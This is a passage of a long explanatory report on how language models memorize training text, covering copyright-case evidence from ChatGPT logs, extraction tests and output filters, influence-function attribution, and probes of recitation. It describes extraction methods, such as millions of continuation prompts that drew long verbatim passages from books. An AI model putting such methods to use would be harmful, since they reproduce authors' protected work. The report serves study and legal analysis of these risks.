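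The summaries made the problem worse. In an example Cooper invented, the model receives a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches the book's wording. The software counts all eight words as memorized because the summary does not contain five of them in a row, but the model could have assembled the phrase from the summary.

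Cooper also pointed out that the researchers had not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorization. In a control experiment they did run, which they described as showing almost no extraction, GPT-4o reached 19.4% coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. As Cooper observed, the researchers cannot treat that figure as negligible in a control and count it as a fifth of a book in the main results.

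The critique does not apply to the long passages. Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction, because no model could assemble 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary. They are good evidence that the models memorized parts of these books, but weaker evidence that a chatbot can replace a book, which is what matters for the fourth fair use factor. Even if every short match were genuine, the result would be fragments, out of order and mixed with other text. Reassembling them would require the book, which the researchers had also used to write the prompts.

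A revised version of the paper does not cite the critique but includes analyses that bear on it. One groups the covered words by the length of the match they belong to. In the larger of the paper's two main experiments, where average coverage was 48.5%, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and 5.6% were in matches of fifty words or more. In the other, where average coverage was 35.2%, the shares were 89.8% and 1.7%. For most books these figures support Cooper's objection, although Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches. Exceptions include Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's long matches alone cover more than half of the book.

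The revised paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared the 30 books from the smaller experiment with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, nearly a third of the 35.2% reported for the same books. The true share of false matches could be higher. A summary of one novel does not supply the names and events of another, so this control cannot detect phrases that a model assembled from a book's own summary.

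Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the summaries were not responsible. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, given the same kind of summaries, averaged only 7.4% coverage and never matched more than 26 words in a row. However, the modification may have made the models better at turning a detailed summary into book-like prose, whether or not they had memorized the book. The researchers also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the longest match a model produced, but Cooper's objection concerns the many short matches, which that test leaves out. The researchers could run the same procedure on books that appeared after the models' training, where any matches would come from coincidence or borrowed phrases, and subtract the result from the headline figure.

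## How much training text do models hold, and how much reaches users?

How much of its training data a model holds varies by book and by model. Measurements therefore don't fully support the sweeping claims lawyers make on either side of the copyright cases.

### Books in open-weight models

Memorization is easiest to measure in open-weight models, because researchers can see the probabilities they assign to every token of a book. Researchers have tested 14 such models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has memorized some books from beginning to end. With random selection switched off, it can write out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only the first few words.

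Cooper and colleagues also measured how much the same model had memorized of each of the four older books in their matched comparison. They moved through each book in small steps, and at each step they gave the model fifty tokens of the real text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next fifty. They then measured the share of each book covered by continuations whose probability was above the threshold. To see how strong the evidence was, they repeated the count with a threshold 100,000 times as high.

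| Book | Share memorized | Share memorized at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* | Almost none | Almost none |

The shares fall only moderately at the higher threshold, so most of the memorized text is far more probable than unseen prose by the same author.

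A user could obtain much less. Within 100,000 attempts at each passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or at least 18.7% if up to five tokens in each passage may differ. More than half of the novel is memorized in the statistical sense but would practically never appear in an answer. Even the 12.3% requires supplying fifty tokens of the real book before each passage, which someone could do throughout only if they already had the book. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a more serious case because the model needs only the opening as a prompt.

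Tests that count only exact copies can also miss many near-exact ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in an older Llama model. Given the text before it, the model reproduces the passage word for word about one time in seven. Its most probable continuation is a slightly altered version, so a test that checks only that continuation for an exact match would find no copy. The combined probability of the exact passage and two close variants is about 36%.

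The same researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia and counted a passage as extractable if the model would write it at least once in a thousand attempts. By that standard, they could extract 1.42% of passages exactly and 2.57% nearly exactly. The second figure is more useful for copyright, because changing a word or two does not stop a copy from infringing.

Companies do not publish the weights of their most capable commercial models, which makes it harder to measure how much training text those models hold. Researchers reported in January 2026 that they had recovered between a few percent of a book and nearly all of it from such models, and that most attempts yielded little.

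### Why a model cannot store everything

A model has far too few parameters to hold all its training text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a language model can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything the models could later predict had to be memorized.

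The same estimate gives Llama 3.1 70B, with its 70 billion parameters, this capacity:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes

Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has less than 0.02 bits of capacity per training token. Even after very good compression, English prose takes roughly one bit per character, or about four bits per token. Storing the whole training set would therefore take about 60 trillion bits, some 240 times what the model can hold. The real shortfall is larger, because the weights must also hold grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

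The estimate is rough, since Morris and colleagues worked with much smaller models than Llama, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. The estimate is much less informative about any one book. At four bits per token, a 100,000-word novel takes about 530,000 bits, so a model of this size could hold some 470,000 novels if it held nothing else. A company therefore cannot show that a particular book is missing from its model by pointing to the size of the training set.

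A model is more likely to retain text that appears often in its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Suppose that memorizing a fifty-token passage uses 200 bits of the model's capacity. If the passage appears once, memorizing it improves the model's predictions in one place, while learning a rule of grammar improves them in billions. If the passage appears a thousand times, in reviews, quotations and pirated copies, the same 200 bits improve predictions in a thousand places. This probably explains much of why models retain more of a widely quoted novel like *Harry Potter* than of one like *Killer Instinct*.

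OpenAI likewise calls duplication one of the main causes of memorization, and says it has removed repeated passages from its training data since at least 2019. For GPT-3 it added a search for near-duplicates, and for later models it also looked for phrases that recur in otherwise different documents, such as lines often quoted in book reviews. It avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has trained on the rest of the data. It also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Both are standard techniques that make a model less likely to rely on the peculiarities of single examples.

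These measures reduce memorization but do not eliminate it. A developer who removes duplicate files can still leave hundreds of web pages in the training data that each quote a different paragraph of the same novel.

### Is a model a compressed copy?

The plaintiffs' expert in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the journalist Alex Reisner have described models as compressed versions of their training data. Sag, a law professor who supports fair use, rejects that description.

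The word "compressed" has a mathematical basis, because a program that predicts text well can also be used to shorten it. A passage's compressed length is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to guide the model to it, where each answer halves the remaining possibilities. A passage with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten answers. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose take about 200, or four per token. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that only just counts as memorized takes about 70, and one that a user could extract within 100,000 attempts takes no more than about 15. Fifty tokens of a famous speech, each with a probability of 99%, take less than one.

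The fewer answers a passage needs, the more of it the weights already supply. Someone who had both the model and the missing answers could rebuild the book exactly, and researchers have built working compression programs on this principle. The model alone can rebuild only the passages that need almost no answers.

A folder of compressed photographs keeps every picture in slightly less detail, and its owner can open any of them. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, keeps one novel almost perfectly and almost nothing particular to another. The arithmetic therefore supports Sag against the claim that a model contains its training set in compressed form, while the measurements support Reisner and the authors' expert on certain famous books. Copyright owners sue over particular works, so a low average across the training set does not rebut an author whose own book the model can recite. Courts in Munich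 and London have reached different results on whether weights that hold a book legally count as a copy.

### Copied passages in ordinary conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to continue a novel from its opening. In 2024 Michael Aerni and colleagues studied more typical requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. They found that up to 15% of the text in popular chatbots' answers matched snippets on the internet, far more than in text that people wrote for the same tasks. However, they counted matches as short as fifty characters, or about ten words, and many matches of that length are stock phrases or coincidences. Companies have since replaced the models in the study.

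The lawsuits against OpenAI have produced a much larger body of evidence, a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies from the news publishers' articles in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company repeated the figure in an October brief. The expert also searched the sample for the 212 books in the authors' case. The plaintiffs ran their own searches, and OpenAI cites the results in its motions.

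| Searched by | Looking for | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the news publishers' articles | 1.2 |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News group | Their own articles | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | Its own articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its own articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | Its own articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | The authors' 212 books | 0.7 |
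| The authors | Their own books | 0.3 |

The two sides roughly agree on how often copying appears in the logs. OpenAI stresses that the publishers' own analyses gave rates as tiny as its expert's 1.2 per million. Each publisher's rate is lower than that, but each publisher searched only for its own articles, while OpenAI's expert searched for every publisher's. The publishers' rates add up to about 1.4 per million.

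The copied passages were mostly short. The longest that OpenAI mentions from the news searches were 29 and 43 words. For books, 12 of the 14 cases were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Many are shorter than the usual fifty-token minimum, so some may be coincidences or common quotations.

Even at a rate of 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages from the publishers' articles. Because the estimate rests on only 24 cases, the number could be anywhere from roughly 770 to 1,800 through chance alone. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a day, the rate would produce about 440,000 cases a year.

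These projections assume that current models behave like the older ones in the lawsuit, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. They also count only the works of the plaintiffs, who are a small fraction of the world's authors and publishers. The figure can't simply be scaled up to all authors, because the plaintiffs include some of the most quoted writers alive, and models memorize much-quoted text more readily.

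Whether 1,200 is a large number depends on the legal claim. A newspaper needs only one copied answer to sue, though it may have trouble showing that 29 words harmed it. OpenAI cites the rate in arguing fair use, to show that ChatGPT does not replace articles or books, and scattered fragments this short are good evidence for that. The rate also matters for Section 230, because OpenAI could hardly describe ChatGPT's output in general as other people's words if its own expert finds copied words in about one conversation in a million.

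None of these searches measures paraphrase, so they do not test the authors' claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringe copyright. OpenAI says the authors admit that ChatGPT does not give users even excerpts of their books. The Authors Guild argues in its motion that the models do reproduce the authors' material for users, but the evidence is almost entirely blacked out in the public version.

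### Attempts to force copying

Logs record what people happened to ask for. Experts on both sides also tested what the models would produce on request. OpenAI's expert first prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then chose 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and used more than 9,400 prompts designed to make the models reproduce them. On average, the models reproduced 2.3% of an article.

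The experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, including on models that the public cannot use and with settings unavailable in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, they obtained partial text from less than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of these articles. OpenAI compares this with the 16% that the plaintiffs in the Google Books case recovered from snippets.

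If the three groups owned all 10.8 million works in the news cases, 2.6% would be about 280,000 articles. The true number must be lower, because other publishers own some of the works and 2.6% is an upper limit, but it could still be very large.

The test on books produced one much longer passage, 1,899 consecutive words of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. It was the longest result from more than 5.3 million prompts submitted by the authors' expert, nearly all of which supplied a passage from a book and told the model to continue it word for word. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of a very long novel. But the length is better evidence of what the weights hold than the percentage is, because a match that long rules out coincidence.

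Tests that force a model to reproduce text can show that the model contains it, but they are weak evidence of how often users receive it. A model that reproduces a chapter only after millions of specially written prompts does not compete with the book. User logs are better evidence of what users receive, if the sample is sound.

### The publishers' objections to the sample

The news publishers object to how OpenAI kept ChatGPT's logs, how it drew the sample of 20 million conversations and what it removed before handing the sample over. In July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to find that the full logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

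The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step, after OpenAI said a larger sample would be too costly to process. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. As a result, more than a million of the conversations they had selected no longer existed when OpenAI produced the sample. OpenAI replaced these and hundreds of thousands of others that it said were affected by a processing error. The publishers say the replacements made up 10% of the sample and left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

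Replacement on that scale could have only a limited effect on the rate. If the missing tenth contained copied passages ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 2.3 per million instead of 1.2, still very low. The wider deletions are harder to assess because they include conversations that users chose to delete. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation, but nobody can now check.

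Redaction could have affected the whole sample. OpenAI used an AI tool to remove personal information before it handed over the conversations in December 2025, and the tool made more than 19 billion deletions. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the next month, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, the remaining redactions still hid their names and web addresses in many places, which made searching harder.

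OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and, as a last safeguard, checks answers as the model writes them. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training text would take too long, so the company ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to reproduce and put those into a Bloom filter, a compact list of digital fingerprints. The filter catches every listed sequence but can occasionally flag others by mistake.

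Conversations recorded after OpenAI installed the filter therefore show only what got past it. That may be the right thing to measure for the fourth fair use factor, because an article that the filter blocked cannot replace the newspaper. But it is a poor measure of how much training text the weights hold. The filter is itself evidence that they hold some, since OpenAI's own tests had found passages that its models tended to recite.

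The publishers say OpenAI did this work in an internal programme called Project Giraffe. They say it had tools to search its training data for their articles, and also had 78 million ChatGPT conversations from which it had removed personal details by June 2023. They say its lawyers were meanwhile telling the court that it had no efficient way to run such searches. OpenAI argued that the 78 million conversations were incomplete and unrepresentative, and that they came from the same body of data as the 20 million.

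In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the filter blocked a lot of copying, these logs should contain more of it than the later sample.

Copied passages from books do not seem to have been more common in the earlier logs. OpenAI says that the authors searched 108 million conversations that overlapped with its sample and found 31 cases. They probably searched both the 20 million later conversations and the 88 million earlier ones, since these add up to exactly 108 million. If the 31 cases include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the earlier logs contained only 17, or about 0.2 per million, compared with 0.7 per million in the later sample. The comparison is rough because the two sides may have counted different things as copying,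 but it suggests that the filter was not the main reason copied passages from books were rare, and that ChatGPT's users seldom asked for them in a way that would have made the model recite them.

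## Can output be traced to the documents behind it?

The experts who searched ChatGPT's logs knew whose articles they were looking for. The company that the lender sues for libel instead starts with one answer, which accuses the lender of forging loan papers, and needs to find whoever made that accusation first.

Someone tracing an answer might look for training documents that contain the same words, or for the documents that led the model to write them. These aren't always the same documents. A match can be a coincidence, and a chatbot may repeat an accusation from a blog post in words the blogger never used.

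### Finding the same words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organization, built a tool called OLMoTrace to find where a model's output matches the wording of its training documents. It works on Ai2's OLMo models because Ai2 publishes everything it trains them on. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches all of them in a few seconds.

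Ai2 built an index in advance that lists every position in the training data, sorted in dictionary order by the words that follow, so all the places where someone wrote "the lender forged" are next to each other. To trace an answer, the software looks up where the text from each token onward would fall in this order. The entry just before or just after that place shares the longest run of opening words with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match that starts at that token.

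Most of these matches are common phrases. To find the interesting ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest product, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace showed the user ten documents containing the same words. Any of them could have contributed to the sentence, and the model could probably have written it even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer, or even as support for it.

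The tool can also miss the real source, because it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code in which researchers had renamed variables and other elements. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens but much worse on passages longer than 15. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. A copied story with new character names would cause the same problem.

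### Measuring influence

The influence of a document on an output is the difference the document made to the output's probability. Researchers usually measure it with natural logarithms:

influence = ln P(output, trained with the document) − ln P(output, trained without it)

An influence of 1 means the document multiplied the output's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 means it raised the probability by about 10%. A negative influence means it made the output less likely.

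Measuring this directly would take a new training run for every document. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate it from the finished model instead:

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

- g(document) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It contains one number for each weight, giving how fast the model's error on the document would change if that weight changed slightly. It therefore records which way the document pushed each weight during training.
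- g(output) is the same list for the output. If the two lists point the same way, training on the document also made the output more likely.
- H, the Hessian, records how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, scales the document's push. One document can barely move a weight that a great deal of other text holds in place.

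Imagine a model with a single weight, which determines whether it continues "The lender" with "forged" or "offered". Its developers train it on ten sentences, four of which continue with "forged", so it learns to give that word a probability of 40%. The gradient for one of those four sentences is −(1 − 0.4), or −0.6, and the gradient for the output "forged" is the same. Each of the ten sentences adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to H, which comes to 2.4. The influence of the sentence is therefore:

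(−0.6 × −0.6) / 2.4 = 0.15

The formula predicts that without this sentence the probability of "forged" would fall to 0.4 × e^(−0.15), or 34.4%. Retraining on the other nine sentences, three of which contain "forged", would give 33.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Training sentences | Sentence removed | Influence on "forged" | Probability before | Predicted after removal | Actual after retraining |
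|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 4 have "forged" | One with "forged" | 0.15 | 40% | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| 10, of which 4 have "forged" | One with "offered" | −0.10 | 40% | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| 1,000, of which 400 have "forged" | One with "forged" | 0.0015 | 40% | 39.94% | 39.94% |
| 10, of which 1 has "forged" | The one with "forged" | 0.90 | 10% | 4.1% | 0% |

If 400 training sentences contain the word, removing any one of them barely changes the word's probability, although removing all 400 would bring it to zero. If only one sentence contains the word, the formula badly underestimates the effect of removing that sentence, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the sentence counts in training.

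### Approximating and checking the estimates

H is too large to calculate for a real model. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with eight billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the model as independent and replaces each layer's part of H with much smaller tables. This let them study models at Anthropic with up to 52 billion weights.

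The gradients needed to rank an entire training set for one question take about as much computation as training the model, so researchers usually search a sample and may miss the most influential documents.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the weights, which is not true of language models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret an influence score as the model's response to counting a sentence slightly more in training, not as a direct prediction of how retraining without that sentence would change the model.

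Retraining a model without a document is the best check of that document's effect, but it is noisy. Two models trained on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one document, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 short texts, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 that each left out a different text.

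A test that needs less compute removes many documents at once. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a standard version, which takes 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data, and checks whether the influence scores correctly rank the models by their error on a given text. Other researchers delete the documents with the highest influence scores and retrain. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this for four test passages, deleting up to 0.6% of the training data each time.

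Influence functions have had mixed results in tracing outputs to training documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they did poorly in most tests. The researchers attributed this to the approximations used, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights need not change what it writes. Influence functions have done better in other tests, and how well they work depends heavily on what researchers try to trace.

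### Many documents, each with a little influence

Grosse and colleagues searched millions of training sequences for the sources of particular answers. In eight examples they plotted, no sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. A document would need an influence far above 1 to account for a whole answer by itself, so they concluded that many documents had contributed to each answer.

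In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the example. Because there were millions of sequences, that 1% still included tens of thousands.

The researchers also used famous quotations to test whether their method could recognize memorized text. The 100 most influential sequences all contained nearly identical passages. For Tolstoy's line about happy families, the top result in the largest model was a book review that began with the quotation. Its influence was only 0.009, meaning it raised the probability of the line by less than 1%. The example with 400 sentences suggests that this is because a model can memorize a line without depending much on any one copy of it.

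### Tracing facts

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested the natural expectation that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer are the ones that contain the fact. The study used a model with eight billion weights and searched all 365 million web passages in its training data for those behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

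Researchers compared their own influence method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and Gecko ranks them by similarity in meaning. To measure influence, they gave the trained model one extra training step on each top-ranked passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
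|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search methods such as BM25 were better at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model as BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages only made the answer more likely in a general way. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of an American professor whose first name was also Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

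The same researchers looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. The top ten passages included one that supported the wrong answer for only 28.5% of them, and many of those answers turned out to be right. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". If false accusations arise in the same way as these errors, a company sued for libel will often find that nobody made the accusation before its chatbot did.

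Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned a fact from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many of the sentences that mentioned only one half. They then took the facts that only the original models knew and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

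When tracing methods looked for the training sentences behind a fact, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. The same methods did much better on some rules of grammar, reaching 86% for phrases like "there are few cars".

The Wikipedia model had learned to pick the right answer for about 660 facts with enough support in its training data. When the supporting sentences were removed from that data, it lost only 261 of those facts. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also reach a correct answer from general associations. A model might therefore still make an accusation even if every document containing it were deleted from the training data.

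Repetition also makes outputs harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They gave an open-weight model extra training on documents about imaginary functions, each of which always returned one fixed value. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents the model had learned them from. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

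They attributed part of the failure to averaging over a whole document when only a few tokens contain the fact. Another part comes from the factor (1 − p) in the gradient, which made the gradient −0.6 in the lender example. As the model's probability for a token, p, approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the text a model has learned best can leave the weakest signal. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points.

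Part of the correction, removing the factor from TRAK, also worked on facts about the real world. When the researchers deleted the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 8%. When they instead deleted the documents ranked highest without the factor, accuracy fell by 40%, so the corrected ranking had found documents that mattered much more. Even so, Yu and colleagues advise caution about using existing attribution methods in copyright disputes.

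### Tracing reasoning

A model that solves a problem could be repeating a solution from its training data or applying a method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell which was happening in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

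For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% of the time in the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, outside the top 500.

Many of the influential documents contained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included the formula for a slope, in mathematical notation or as code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

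This is good evidence that the models applied shared procedures, at least in simple mathematics, but weaker evidence about how many documents they used. Each sampled document usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for more of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, though the researchers thought this might be noise. They searched only a sample of the training data, so they could not rule out that the models had relied on rare documents outside it, but they gave reasons to doubt this.

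More recent work also connects reasoning to whole kinds of text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers made a model begin its answers to problems with "Okay". Its internal activity then resembled its activity on worked reasoning in its training data, and 97% of its answers included phrases for checking the work, compared with 5% when the answers began with "To". The experiment measured resemblance but did not test what would happen if developers removed the worked examples from the training data.

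### Using attribution in court

A copyright claim requires a copied work, and a long match is better evidence of copying than an influence score. If a chatbot writes out 200 words of a newspaper article, the newspaper can use the match to identify the work and a matched comparison to rule out coincidence. It doesn't matter which copy of the article the model learned from. The relevant test is to remove all the copies together, because a company might argue that deleting the newspaper's own page would have changed nothing, and that could be true of each copy taken separately, as it was for the 400 sentences about the lender.

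Influence without similar words is not evidence of copying, but some researchers have proposed using it to share out music royalties. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attribution methods on four music generators and found that some recordings scored highly for almost everything a model produced. Paying by those scores would reward some musicians for nearly every song, whatever it sounded like. The researchers therefore split each score into the recording's average across all songs, the additional amount it averages across similar songs, and the remainder particular to the new song. A score of 3.0, for example, might split into 2.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

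Section 230 protects a company only when the information came from another provider. The best evidence of that would be an earlier document making the same accusation as the chatbot, and ordinary search finds such documents more reliably than influence functions do. The company would still have to connect the document to the answer. A high influence score would help, particularly for a single obscure post, because the score is less likely to be diluted by other documents that repeat the accusation.

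The influence of thousands of documents on the answer would not help the company if none of them accused this lender. Volokh's objection to the remixing argument implies that documents that supply only the pieces of an accusation do not provide it, however much they influenced the answer. The same is true when a model applies a learned method and reaches a false conclusion about a person, because the people who taught it the method said nothing about that person.

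Outsiders can do little of this. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as largely unsolved and notes that commercial services do not disclose the training data it requires. Even with an open-weight model, the blogger could calculate the gradient for his own post, but without the training data he could not compare the post's influence with that of other documents or learn whether anyone else in the data had made the accusation. Links that a chatbot supplies after searching the web are different because the system has a record of the pages it used.

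The lender would therefore have to ask the court to order the company to search its training data, as the news publishers did with OpenAI's logs. The company has its own reason to search. If a thorough search that covers reworded versions finds no earlier accuser, that is strong evidence for the lender.

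## What happens inside a language model when it recites and when it composes?

Attribution methods try to identify the training documents that influenced an output. Other researchers study the trained model while it writes. If reciting an article and composing a new sentence involve different processes inside the model, an expert might be able to tell a court which one produced the accusation against the lender.

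A language model processes text in layers (OLMo 2 7B has 32). At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and others called MLPs transform each token's activations separately. The activations in the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

Researchers can read a model's activations, often by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize some property of the text from them. They can also intervene by setting a component's activations to zero, or replacing them with those from a different text, to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

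### Reading the activations

The small open model Pythia-70M can recite the opening of the MIT License, a legal notice attached to much free software, almost word for word. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a probe can recognize this kind of recitation. For each memorized text, they wrote a control of the same length and style that the model had not memorized. For example, "Permission is hereby granted" became "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Because a probe trained on one pair could succeed just by spotting the words, they trained it on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen.

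They also measured how well a probe could tell apart two paraphrases that the model had not memorized. In the middle layers it was right about 70% of the time in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B, so most of a high score could have nothing to do with memorization. The relevant measure is the accuracy above this baseline, which averaged 19 percentage points across the layers in GPT-2 Medium, 30 in Mistral-7B and 35 in Pythia-70M. An untrained Pythia-70M with random weights also scored 19 points, against 32 for the trained model in the same test, so training explains only part of the effect.

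Rupa and Andy then removed from the activations whatever the probe was reading:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here h is the list of activations and w is the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1. If h were (3, 4) and w were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). Removing this direction cut the signature from 64 points to 16 at the layer where it was strongest. The model still recited, and the typical probability of each memorized token fell by at most 11%, so what the probe found accompanies recitation but does little to produce it.

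Conversely, five published methods for making a model forget a text changed what the model wrote but left the signature in place. A company therefore can't show that a book is gone from the weights just by showing that its model no longer recites it.

An internal sign of recitation found in one model may not appear in another. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models from six families. When they added random noise to the activations in the first layer, later layers repaired part of the damage, but less of it for memorized text, which suggests that recitation depends on narrower pathways. They also switched off attention heads one at a time and found that, within a model, many of the same heads mattered for different kinds of memorized text, but the layers containing those heads differed between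 families.

### Does recitation have machinery of its own?

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized text into three categories. Models recite passages that appear many times in the training data, reconstruct predictable templates by filling in a pattern, and recollect passages that appear only a few times.

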